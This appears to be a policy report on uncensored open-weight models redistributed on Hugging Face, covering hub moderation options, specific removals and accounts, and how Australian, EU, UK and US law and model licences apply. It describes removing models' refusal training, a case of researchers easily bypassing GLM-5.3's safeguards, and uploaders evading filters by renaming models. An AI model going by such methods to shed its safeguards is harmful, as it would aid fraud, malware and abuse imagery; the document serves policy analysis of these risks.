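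Such a delay would hinder some people more than others. Capable criminals could make their own uncensored models within hours, but a novelist or novice fraudster who has never trained a model would have to learn how or pay a service. A hub can't tell which of them is downloading a file, but it can see whether the uploader advertised the model for fiction or for ransomware.

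## What a hub can do about these uploads

Hugging Face doesn't ban uncensored models as a class. Its content policy forbids models designed to attack computers but doesn't settle whether removing a model's refusals is itself a violation. The company deletes a few uncensored models and leaves thousands online. It also has milder options, such as warning labels and access restrictions, but most apply to one repository at a time, and a popular model has copies in many.

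### What the content policy forbids

An argument over one model seems to have prompted Hugging Face's first detailed rules. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan and uploaded it as GPT-4chan. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that Delangue, the chief executive, was at first willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors try it with one click. The staff then decided to block it completely, although the company had no content policy to apply.

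Since June 2023 Hugging Face has had a list of restricted content that covers models as well as comments. Gorwa and Veale point out that a hub can judge a model by what its maker intended, by what it could do, or by what people have done with it. Intention is the easiest to judge because uploaders often state it. A hub has to test a model to find out what it can do and look beyond its own site to see how people use it.

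Hugging Face's rules on cyberattacks are based mainly on intention. They ban content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", as reproduced in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* on ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms. Taken literally, the second ban could cover any model that writes malware on request, including some unmodified ones. Hugging Face evidently doesn't apply it that way, because it hosts thousands of models that would probably write malware if asked.

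A further clause gives Hugging Face much more freedom. ConductAtlas' *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content* quotes the clause, which says the company may moderate other content in response to "evolving challenges posed by advancements in Machine Learning". Hugging Face could use it to remove every uncensored model without changing its rules. The only principle the clause mentions is consent, which helps in deciding what to do about a model that makes fake nude pictures of a real person but is little help with one that explains phishing.

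Before uploading a model, uploaders must take steps to reduce the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. This is the closest thing to a rule against removing refusals, because removing them usually raises that risk. However, ConductAtlas labels this as a duty for Australian users, so it may not apply to most producers.

The Hugging Face policy online in August 2026 was dated 10 April 2025, about seven months before Heretic made uncensored models easy to produce. Hugging Face could update it quickly, because users who keep using the site for ten days after a change count as having accepted it.

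### The GLM-5.3 removal

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3 uploaded by an account called Audnai. The model's name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found in November that another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same account was still available to anyone who accepted its conditions. Audnai claimed this one refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The account also offered an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, a large Chinese model.

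Other accounts advertised similar models. One called its version of DeepSeek "Cybersecurity-Unleashed", and huihui-ai had a collection named "CyberStrike-OffSec". The GLM-5.3 model whose creators claimed it had produced working ransomware was also still online.

Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. The most obvious explanation is the removed model's name, in which the uploader said it was "for offensive cyber", but another model "built for offensive cybersecurity" stayed up. Perhaps nobody had reported that one. In the enforcement clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, Hugging Face describes acting after it receives and reviews a report.

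According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This lets the uploader reply, but someone reporting a hacking model may not want its makers to see the complaint.

If Hugging Face judges models by their names, uploaders can get around the rule by choosing blander names. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found a similar loophole on Civitai, where a model could stay up as long as the pictures advertising it were not sexually explicit. The rule still has some value, because a novice looking for a hacking model is more likely to find one with "offensive cyber" in its name, and a producer who can't advertise that purpose will probably attract fewer novices. But the rule doesn't change the weights, and people who already know which model they want can ignore the description.

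GitHub has dealt with this problem for longer because security researchers publish working attack code there. It allows such code for research and restricts it only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. For AI tools that people could use to make illegal or non-consensual sexual images, GitHub considers both how a project is set up and how its author markets it.

A model hub could do the same. It might allow a general model with its refusals removed, but treat it as an attack tool if its producer had also trained it on attack data or packaged it with hacking software. Renaming the model would not change how the hub classified it. The hub would need staff who could tell the two kinds of model apart, and it would still have to decide what to do about professional security testers, who use attack tools legitimately.

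Even a perfectly consistent rule would have had little effect on attackers using GLM-5.3, because Fasano and colleagues easily got past the original model's safeguards. To hinder them, Hugging Face would have had to remove the original as well.

### Labels and warnings

The mildest measure is a label. Uploaders can mark a repository "Not For All Audiences", and Hugging Face can also add the label. According to a Hugging Face newsletter, visitors then see a warning and have to click "View Content" to continue. They can turn the warnings off in their settings. In *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*, staff member no-mad requested the label for an unfiltered language model, and the model's page now has the warning.

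A label takes almost no effort to add and is easy to reverse if it is wrong. It mainly helps people who come across a model by accident. Anyone looking for an uncensored model will click through, and someone who downloads one with a command in Ollama probably never sees the page.

The current label is also too vague to be very useful. It can cover erotic fiction and hacking tools, and it doesn't indicate whether anyone removed a model's refusals. A label for models with their refusals removed would let a company block them on its own network and would make them much easier to count. Producers already do something similar by putting "abliterated" in their models' names so that people can find them. If a hub used that word to hide or restrict models, many producers would stop using it.

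Labelling of image models can be patchy. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied 23,947 image models that uploaders advertised for purposes that major hubs prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual images and copyrighted characters. CivArchive, a site that preserves access to image models, stores many of its files on Hugging Face. Only 11.68% of the Hugging Face repositories holding these files had the warning label. The description was missing or empty in 80.47% of them, which left moderators with very little information.

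Some uploaders also disguise words that a filter might catch, for example by writing "CR1M3". The researchers found only 66 models with names like this, so most uploaders apparently saw no need to disguise them. Some uploaders put forbidden words in their own descriptions so that the filters on stricter hubs would reject stolen copies.

### Gating

Gating on Hugging Face often only requires people to share their username and email address with the uploader, as *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) notes. Some uploaders ask for more information or approve each request themselves.

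A gate discourages people who are only curious, and it creates a record of who downloaded the model. Gorwa and Veale add that terms a user must click to accept are generally easier to enforce than terms posted on a website. But the record goes to the uploader. On Audnai's gated model, the person who removed the safeguards sets the conditions and receives the users' details, which seems a poor way to keep criminals out.

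Hugging Face could run the gate itself and ask users to explain why they need the model. This would suit security teams and researchers, who can usually wait a day for approval. It would take many more staff than the current system, and a criminal could still lie or use somebody else's account.

Copying is a bigger problem, because someone who gets access to a gated model can publish compressed copies that aren't gated. The hub's conditions would be effective only if they applied to all the copies too, and the hub would first have to find them.

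### Removal from search and recommendations

Hugging Face lists "unranking" among its possible actions. A hub can leave a model online but keep it out of search results and lists of popular models. People with a direct link can still download it, so a research team that depends on the model keeps access to it.

Ranking can strongly affect which models people notice. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) looked at image-editing apps that Hugging Face's default ranking placed near the top. The researchers asked the models behind them to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven of the nine leading models did so on the first simple request. Hugging Face could have stopped recommending those apps without deleting anything.

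The same could work for language models, since uncensored versions have appeared on the hub's list of trending models. Novices would be affected most. Garcia and colleagues found that developers favour whatever is easiest to install, which gives some reason to expect that fewer people would use models that were harder to find.

Outside lists limit the effect of hiding a repository from Hugging Face's search. CivArchive keeps its own catalogue of image models and links directly to the files, so its visitors don't need that search. Someone could run a similar catalogue for uncensored language models, and a few hundred links would cover the popular ones.

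### Rules about how people upload

A hub could require uploaders to name the model they started from. If every redistributor named the uncensored version it had converted, a hub that removed that version could find most of its copies in seconds. Naming only the developer's original, such as Alibaba's Qwen, would not be very useful, since thousands of harmless models come from the same source.

Such a rule wouldn't stop anyone by itself, and some people would lie. A hub could check some declarations by comparing weights, as ZipLLM does. Even without checks, a required field would probably get the information from many honest redistributors who leave it out because nobody asks for it. They might object less to this than to any other rule here.

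Storage quotas affect the largest accounts without anyone having to judge a model's content. Because they ignore content, they're also a poor safety measure. A redistributor who runs out of space will presumably keep the most downloaded models, which may well include the uncensored ones.

Limits on the number of uploads would affect the same accounts. Hugging Face's 2023 rules treated "excessive bulk activity" as spam, and the current rules forbid "excessive or irrelevant data" without defining either term. mradermacher published 2,905 compressed copies of uncensored models in about 26 months, nearly four a day. A limit of one upload a day would have cut that output by about three quarters, unless the team had opened more accounts.

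A daily limit on uploads would hardly affect producers, most of whom publish only a few models. It would also slow down people who convert ordinary models, unless the hub could identify uncensored uploads and limit only those.

### Matching known files and testing models

A hub can stop exact copies of a removed model's files from being uploaded again by keeping their hashes and rejecting any upload that matches. Hugging Face already calculates hashes to save storage, so this would take very little extra work.

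Hash matching works best against people who copy files without changing them. Wang, Xu and Lin found two Hugging Face repositories with the same 9,982 file names, including 365 of the harmful image models in their study. If the files are also identical, a hub that had banned one set could remove the other automatically. The researchers suggest that hubs share hashes and tell each other when they remove a model. That could catch many automatic mirrors on other sites if those sites cooperated, but CivArchive doesn't publish a content policy.

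When a redistributor converts a model to another format, the copy has a different hash from the original, so the hub would need a separate entry for every version in every format. Hash matching therefore works much better for blocking files the hub has already identified than for finding new conversions of the same model.

Testing how a model behaves would avoid this difficulty, but it takes longer. Lin and colleagues decided that testing the models on Hugging Face was impractical. The site had 700,000 models by June 2024, and installing each one would take at least ten minutes, or more than 13 years in total on one machine.

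But a hub wouldn't have to test everything. Uploads of uncensored models peaked at around 1,000 a month in early 2026. At ten minutes each, installing all of them would take one machine about a week. The largest models need expensive hardware and the tests themselves take time, but a company of Hugging Face's size could probably afford to check uploads that already looked suspicious. In August 2026, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether image apps can undress people, so automatic testing is feasible in at least one area.

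A test can show that a model answers harmful requests, but some unmodified models answer them too. Before acting on the result, the hub would need a rule about how willing a model may be to answer such requests.

A hub that checks models before publication can block them before anyone makes copies, which is a big advantage over deleting them later. *Deepfakes on Demand* reports that Civitai blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for generating child sexual abuse material, and removed about five to ten models a month. Screening for such models is easier to justify because no uploader has a legitimate reason to publish one. With uncensored language models, a hub would have to delay many legitimate uploads to catch the worst ones.

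### How much deletion would remove

When a popular model breaks the rules, deleting the original repository leaves most of the copies on the hub. For example, Garcia and colleagues found roughly 1,800 copies of huihui-ai's 192 originals on other accounts, so deleting the originals would remove only 9.6% of the group. Almost all the copies people run on their laptops would remain.

Deleting the work of a few redistributors would remove far more:

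| What Hugging Face deletes | Accounts affected | Repositories removed | Share of all 12,360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| huihui-ai's originals | 1 | 192 | 1.6% |
| Originals from the 22 busiest producers | 22 | About 1,080 | 8.7% |
| mradermacher's compressed copies | 1 | 2,905 | 23.5% |
| Compressed copies from the three largest redistributors | 3 | 4,205 | 34.0% |

However, 34% is a share of repositories. A much smaller share of models would become unavailable, because most of the originals would remain and other accounts could convert them again. If other accounts replaced half of the deleted copies, the lasting reduction in repositories would be 17%. They would probably start with the most popular models, so use could fall by even less.

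Removing a model completely is hard because the hub has to find every copy. If it had an 80% chance of finding each repository, independently of the others, it would find an original and both of its copies 51% of the time (0.8³). It would find a typical huihui-ai model and all nine of its copies only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Even with a 95% chance per repository, it would miss at least one of the ten 40% of the time.

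To get ahead of redistributors, a hub would also have to enforce a new rule against uncensored language models much faster than Hugging Face has enforced some of its existing rules. An uncensored Qwen3.6-27B was available a day after Alibaba's release, while Hugging Face has sometimes taken months to remove models that clearly broke its rules. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) cites reporting that some models for making sexual images of real people stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests. Many of those had come from Civitai after a ban there. When Transformer investigated similar models for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face removed only some of the ones it heard about.

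Even the fastest deletion has limited effect because Hugging Face can't remove copies from other hubs. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models on their list on at least one of five other hubs, which didn't include Ollama.

### What happened to Triangle104

Triangle104, one of the three largest redistributors, had 936 compressed copies on Hugging Face when Garcia and colleagues collected their data, or 7.6% of all the repositories they found. The profile and the models later disappeared. Garcia and colleagues don't explain why, so the owner may have deleted the account, or Hugging Face may have suspended it.

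They cite the case to show how little a removal achieves, and write that the copies "continue to persist" elsewhere. That is plausible, because mradermacher converts many models and takes requests for others, but they don't say how many copies survive. Some of the 936 may have been the only compressed version of a model. If so, people who wanted one would have had to make it themselves or ask another redistributor.

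A researcher could measure the effect of suspending an account fairly easily by taking the list of 936, identifying the original for each, and checking how many still had a compressed copy on Hugging Face or Ollama. Repeating the search after one month and six months would show how quickly other accounts filled the gaps. These counts would be better evidence than any calculated estimate, and the data probably still exist.

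In the meantime, the disappearance reduces what Hugging Face could gain by acting against the other two, mradermacher and RichardErkhov. Together they had 3,269 copies, or 26% of the original total.

### Whom a suspension would hurt

Suspending an account removes everything on it. RichardErkhov had 364 uncensored models among more than 26,000, so a suspension would take down about 70 other models for each uncensored one. A hub could instead delete only the 364. The same applies to mlx-community, where thousands of members publish conversions under one name and many of those members have nothing to do with uncensored models.

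The case against Triangle104 would have been stronger, since that account chose models by looking for words related to uncensoring. mradermacher is harder to judge because, although most of its recorded output was uncensored, the team runs a conversion service that handles ordinary models the same way. Punishing the team for models that other people made and requested seems unfair unless Hugging Face has first told it which ones to avoid.

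An easier option would be for Hugging Face to give the large redistributors a list of the models it has removed and ask them to delete their copies and stop making new ones. Asking uploaders to cooperate is already the first item on its list of enforcement actions. Since these accounts have automated most of their work, they could check the list before each conversion. If a team refused, Hugging Face would have a much better reason to suspend it. Independent redistributors could still convert the banned models, but they would have to replace the output of the accounts that now do most of the conversions.

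Automated enforcement would also make mistakes. Garcia and colleagues rejected 30% of their search results as irrelevant, so a hub that deleted everything they found would have removed many repositories unrelated to uncensoring. An AI classifier would probably do better, but a hub should measure its error rate before using it to delete repositories.

The remaining seven would include models that people use for research, fiction and security work. A security team that needs an uncensored model for emergencies should be able to get it through gated access.

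### Notices and appeals

If Hugging Face removes a model, the uploader can complain to the company, which promises to review the uploader's arguments and respond. The uploader can also go to an outside certified dispute settlement body. However, ConductAtlas found no set notice period before a suspension and no deadline for resolving a complaint. In copyright disputes, by contrast, the claimant has 14 business days to take legal action after Hugging Face accepts the uploader's counter-notice.

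A suspended user may also be unable to retrieve files that exist nowhere else, and anyone who relied on those files would lose them too. Hugging Face could avoid much of this damage by restricting downloads first and deleting the files only after an appeal, except for malware or material that is illegal to possess.

Unexplained removals have been a problem for years. In 2023 Hugging Face took down two models that apparently imitated the singing voice of Xi Jinping, China's leader. It published a partly redacted removal request for one and none for the other. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* noted that similar models of the American president stayed up. Without a stated reason, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was applying a licence, following a law or responding to political pressure.

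The GLM-5.3 removal has also left uploaders unsure what the rules allow. Audnai may have broken them by advertising the model for attacks, by producing it at all, or in some way that isn't public. If Hugging Face published a short reason with each removal, producers would know what to change, and redistributors would know whether their copies were allowed.

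## What the law requires of hubs and uploaders

Publishing an uncensored general-purpose text model is generally legal in Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The rules that come closest to restricting it mostly concern sexual images. Who is responsible depends on whether the problem is a model file, a tool that runs the model or the model's output.

### Files, hosted tools and outputs

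The uploader decides what a model file contains, and the hub distributes the file. Lawmakers who want to control these files therefore have to put duties on uploaders, hubs or both.

A hosted tool, which Hugging Face calls a Space, runs a model for its visitors. A visitor to an image-editing Space uploads a photo, types a request and gets a new picture without downloading a model. The model's developer, the person who built the Space and Hugging Face could each have done something to prevent a harmful result. The people running the tool can filter requests or switch it off, which nobody can do with a downloaded model.

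The person who asks a model for output, meaning a picture or text, is usually legally responsible for what they do with it. Someone who uses an uncensored model to write a phishing email commits the same fraud as someone who writes it by hand. A website that displays an illegal picture may also have to remove it.

A rule about one of these often doesn't affect the others. For example, a hub could delete a fake nude within hours of a complaint and still offer the model used to make it.

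### Australia's duty to enforce the terms

In November 2025, under pressure from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, Hugging Face began requiring uploaders to reduce the risk of child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material. eSafety had found that Australians were downloading models from hubs such as Hugging Face and using them to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it showing real children. eSafety says the duty applies to all account holders, so it may also bind producers outside Australia.

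The rule behind the change is Australia's Designated Internet Services Standard, which took effect in December 2024. According to eSafety's *Unlawful Material Codes and Standards* (2026), an enforcement grace period ended in June 2025. The standard covers material so extreme that Australia's classification system would refuse to classify it.

Hugging Face has a legal duty to enforce its new terms if it learns from a user's report or its own checks that an uploader has broken them. Companies can normally choose how strictly to enforce their own terms. If Hugging Face fails to act, eSafety can seek penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. eSafety can also ask the Federal Court to block a service that has broken the rules twice and poses a significant risk to the community, but it can't ban one itself.

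The duty begins only when Hugging Face becomes aware of a breach. The requirement to take "appropriate steps" is vague, so an uploader might argue that a warning on the model card is enough. The standard also doesn't cover the large-scale production of fake nudes of adults, though eSafety can use other powers to get individual images removed.

Hosted tools have been easier to deal with. In September 2025 eSafety warned a British company that ran "nudify" websites, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. The sites had about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. The company then withdrew access there, which it could do because every request went through its own servers.

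### The EU ban on sexual deepfake systems

AI Forensics' July 2026 tests found that seven of nine leading image-editing models on Hugging Face would undress a clothed woman. The researchers also used a language model to search the code of nearly 500 popular Spaces for safeguards. Only 3% of the Spaces checked the pictures they produced, and none checked the requests.

The researchers ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week to find out what people ask for. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They collected 1,081 different submissions, of which 73% were sexual. About 53 of the sexual requests, or 6.7%, involved a minor.

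AI Forensics seems too confident when it argues that the 73% is a lower bound because it hadn't advertised its Spaces as sexual. People who got an error message may have reworded their request and tried again, which would count as a new submission. People who only want to remove a background can also use many other tools, so they may be less likely to visit a Space. The number of requests about minors is alarming even if the percentages are too high.

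*Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the European Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the EU's rules on online services and AI. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content.

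A new ban in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market, breaks the ban in either of these cases:

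- The provider intends the system to make such material.
- The system foreseeably and repeatably makes it "without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider has no adequate safeguards.

A user breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The law's introductory notes, published by the Council of the EU (2026), list refusal training among the possible safeguards. When people get around a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for how it released the system, and the notes mention open-source releases as an example. The provider presumably wouldn't have to fix copies already on other people's computers.

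Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, had urged lawmakers not to endanger open-source AI through overregulation. The new rules partly address that concern. Anyone who removes the safeguards from an open model is responsible for the modified model as a new system (Köver (2026), *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*).

How the ban applies to files is less clear, because it covers "AI systems" and the AI Act treats models separately. The Act's article on scope lists the two side by side, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy (2026) shows. Under another note in the Act, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. A Space that digitally undresses people is clearly a system, but a checkpoint in a repository may not be.

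In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (2026), the Swedish commentator Henrik Alexandersson argues that anyone who trains an adapter to undress people is the provider of a banned system and can't legally upload it in the EU, but he concedes that the ban may not apply to the weights in the same way. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) recommended that the new rules also cover the misuse of open-weight models. The Commission could settle the question in its guidelines on the ban, whose draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027.

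### Notice and action

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may be more useful against files. A host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it must act promptly once it knows. It must provide an easy way to report content, and a notice should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location. If a careful host could tell from the notice that the content is illegal, without a detailed legal analysis, it can no longer claim it didn't know.

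"Illegal content" includes anything that breaks EU law or the law of a member country, so a model file could count if distributing it is illegal. The host must also explain a removal to the uploader, even when the file broke only the host's own terms. An uploader in the EU who lost a model as Audnai did would be entitled to a reason, but journalists would not.

The system deals poorly with copies. A complainant might have to find and report ten addresses for a typical huihui-ai model and its copies, because a notice about one address doesn't oblige a hub to search for the rest. The Act also doesn't allow governments to make hosts monitor everything they store.

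Shultz and colleagues studied fake sexual images of members of the European Parliament and found other weaknesses in the Act. It depends on victims to find and report the material and sets no fixed deadline for removal. Its strictest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face had about 18 million users worldwide when Nvidia agreed to buy it, but the Act also counts visitors without accounts, so that figure doesn't show whether the hub reaches that threshold.

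When the EU ban on sexual deepfake systems began to apply, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act to request information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, but not from Hugging Face. The Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* explains that people mostly find these apps through app stores and search engines.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

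The AI Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document each model, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A model usually counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ calculations and can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations may count as posing systemic risk, in which case the provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

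Somebody who modifies such a model can become the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) presume this when the modification takes more than one third of the computing used to train the original. Uncensoring a model comes nowhere near that. A common estimate of training compute is six calculations per weight for each token of training text. Suppose a developer trained a 27-billion-weight model on 30 trillion tokens, and a producer then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals:

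original training: 6 × 27 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁴

one third of that: ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴

fine-tuning: 6 × 27 billion × 10 million ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁸

The producer's fine-tuning would use about a millionth of the computing needed to reach the threshold. If the producer couldn't find out or estimate how much computing the developer had used, the guidelines would set the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model at one third of 10²³ floating-point operations. The fine-tuning would still be about 20,000 times below that. Abliteration usually takes even less computing.

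The one-third figure is only a guide to whether someone has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports that few current modifications should reach one third. It also reports that much smaller ones have changed what a model can do. A regulator could similarly argue that a small edit to a model that is very good at hacking had removed its main safeguard. The argument would be weak for GLM-5.3, because Fasano and colleagues easily got past its original safeguards, but stronger for a model that refused reliably.

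Even if a producer counted as a provider, the added duties would mostly be paperwork. The guidelines limit a modifier's duties to the modification itself, and providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation. None of the ordinary duties requires a model to refuse any request. Only the rules on systemic risk might require refusals, and they apply to few models.

### The British offence and American host immunity

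Under the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026, it is a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The definition of a tool includes "information in electronic form", so the offence clearly covers files, and a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that a model file was a complete AI system.

The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the tool for, so it doesn't cover a general image model merely because people could misuse it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, also wants governments to set clear safety standards for AI development. Its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) calls for safety by design to be non-negotiable, which would put more responsibility on the developers of general models.

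Section 230, a US law, generally prevents people from suing a website as the publisher of what its users upload. It probably protects Hugging Face when a user uploads a model, though courts have rarely had to apply it to model weights. It doesn't protect a company from federal criminal charges or copyright claims. It is also less certain to cover Spaces, because the law applies to information that someone else provides, and Hugging Face's own computers help produce the pictures there.

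The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Shultz and colleagues note that the UK now also has a 48-hour rule. If a model's page on Hugging Face displayed a fake nude of a real woman as a sample, she could try to use the US law to have the picture removed, but the law wouldn't require the hub to remove the model.

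On 30 July 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face about the AI Forensics findings (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She asked how the company reviews Spaces before they become public and how many it has removed. Hugging Face had reportedly said it couldn't technically filter requests or scan outputs across the whole site, so Hassan asked whether it had tried. She also asked what the company, the Space's operator and the model's developer should each do to prevent misuse. She requested answers by 20 August, but the letter didn't impose any new duty.

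Two bills from 2025 would apply to some people who modify models, though neither would ban a text model for being uncensored. The NO FAKES Act would create liability for distributing a product designed mainly to imitate a specific person without permission. It could cover an adapter that reproduces one actor's face, and potentially a hub that distributes it. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue the developers of defective AI systems, and a business that substantially modified a system could be liable as its developer.

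### What the base-model licences allow

A developer can also restrict changes through the licence on the base model. The licences differ greatly:

| Licence | Example | Removing refusals | Main condition for passing on a modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.6-27B | Allowed | Include the licence and state what changed |
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1 | Allowed | Include the copyright notice and licence |
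| Llama community licence | Llama 3.2 | Use policy forbids deliberately removing safety measures | Include the licence and put "Llama" at the start of the name |
| Gemma terms of use | Gemma 3 | Use policy forbids attempts to get around safety filters | Pass on the use restrictions |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Early Stable Diffusion models | Allowed, but the licence forbids a list of harmful uses | Pass on the use restrictions |

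Meta could therefore object to an uncensored version of Llama 3.2, but Alibaba gave up that option for Qwen3.6-27B by choosing the Apache 2.0 licence. Many, but not all, of the other Qwen models that producers favour have the same permissive licence.

A restrictive licence has an effect only if the developer enforces it. Among Western models, Llama has the largest share of uncensored repositories, which suggests that Meta rarely enforces its licence. Enforcement is also harder against redistributors, who may have downloaded a model from a producer's page without accepting Meta's terms. Meta would then have to rely on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights.

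### Adapters and text models under each rule

An adapter can't generate anything without its base model, so a law that defines a model by what it can do might not cover an adapter alone. The table shows how each rule would probably apply to an adapter and to an uncensored general-purpose text model:

| Rule | An adapter alone | An uncensored text model |
|---|---|---|
| Australian standard | Probably covered if uploaded as a model | Partly covered, through the uploader's duty to reduce certain risks |
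| EU ban on sexual deepfake systems | Unclear | Not covered |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Almost never covered | Modifier almost never covered |
| Digital Services Act | Covered if publishing it is illegal | Covered only if another law makes publishing it illegal |
| UK offence | Covered if made for child abuse images | Not covered |
| Take It Down Act | Not covered | Not covered |
| Base-model licence | Depends on the wording | Depends on the licence |

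The UK offence applies most clearly to adapters, because a court can often infer an adapter's purpose from its training images. The purpose of a full checkpoint is harder to infer because it can do thousands of unrelated things.

Publishing an adapter instead of a merged checkpoint should not change the duties under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, since training takes the same computing either way. A regulator would probably assess the adapter and base together, because otherwise a company could escape the rules by splitting its model into two files.

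It is unclear whether the base model's developer could also be responsible under the EU ban on sexual deepfake systems. If anyone can load an undressing adapter with a few clicks, a court might have to decide whether doing so is a "significant technical modification" of the base model. Köver's explanation suggests that the adapter's maker would be responsible, rather than the developer.

Model licences are less clear about adapters. The Gemma terms cover modifications and works based on the model, which probably include adapters. The Llama licence refers to derivative works, a copyright term, and an uploader could argue that an adapter isn't one because it contains none of Meta's weights. Some projects have published deltas, the differences from the original weights, to avoid redistributing restricted weights. But Meta's policy against removing safety measures would still bind a producer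 who accepted the licence to get the base model.

Of these rules, the Australian standard comes closest to restricting text models. Australian classification covers written descriptions as well as images, and pro-terror material can include instructions for an attack. Removing a model's refusals probably makes it more likely to write both kinds of text, yet the producer has promised in Hugging Face's terms to reduce that risk. eSafety could raise this conflict, but its public statements about Hugging Face have focused on image models. If it did, a producer might still be able to comply by keeping refusals on those two subjects and removing the rest.

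Older laws against hacking tools could apply to some specialised text models. The UK's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a program or data intending it to be used to break into computers, or believing that it is likely to be. EU countries must criminalise distributing tools designed mainly for such attacks if the distributor intends criminal use. A prosecutor might use these laws against someone who advertised a model to criminals for making ransomware. A producer who uploaded a general model for fiction and chat would be much harder to convict, even if the model could write the same ransomware.

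## Whether publishing adapters changes the risk or makes control easier

Publishing an uncensored model as an adapter would save space, but it wouldn't make the model noticeably less dangerous, because anyone who loads the adapter runs much the same model. It could make control easier for a hub if people left the adapter as it was, but experience with image models and some early language models suggests that many wouldn't.

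### An adapter and a full checkpoint compared

The table assumes a LoRA adapter of about 200 megabytes for a model whose full checkpoint takes up 54 gigabytes.

| | The adapter, compared with a full checkpoint | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| What the user can do after loading it | About the same | The program ends up using practically the same weights |
| Skill needed | Slightly more | The user needs the right base and a program that loads adapters |
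| Cost of copying | Far lower | The file is about 270 times smaller |
| Dependence on the base | Much greater | The adapter does nothing without it |
| Traceability to the base | Better if the uploader is honest, worse if not | The settings file can name the base, but the adapter has no base weights to compare |
| Ease of inspection | Somewhat better | The file holds only the changes |
| Effect of removal | Mixed | A hub has fewer versions to find, but anyone can keep and re-upload a small file |

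The risk depends mostly on what the user can do with the model. Merging an adapter adds its weight changes to the base model in advance, so the merged model gives practically the same answers as the base model with the adapter loaded separately, apart from small rounding differences on quantised copies. Publishing adapters instead of merged models could therefore reduce harm only by making the uncensored model harder to get or use.

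The extra skill needed to use an adapter depends mostly on the software. vLLM loads an adapter by name, while someone who follows Ollama's current instructions imports a complete model. This difference probably discourages some novices today, but a software update could change that. Customers of a hosted service don't need the skill. Wang, Xu and Lin found that Runware, a company that runs image models for its customers, offered 3,928 of the harmful image models in their study. Of all the models they studied, 95% were adapters.

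In practice, full checkpoints are about as traceable as adapters. In the same study, uploaders named the base of 92.4% of the models. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs collected mostly full or compressed models and could establish the base of 93.7% of the repositories. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts what uploaders disclosed and the second what researchers could work out, but they give no sign that people who publish adapters are more open about where their work comes from.

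An adapter may even make it easier for an uploader to hide the base model. A full checkpoint contains weights very close to the original's, so a hub can compare the two, as ZipLLM does. An adapter contains only the changes, and although its matrix shapes rule out many bases, the hub would have to try the adapter on each remaining candidate to see which one worked.

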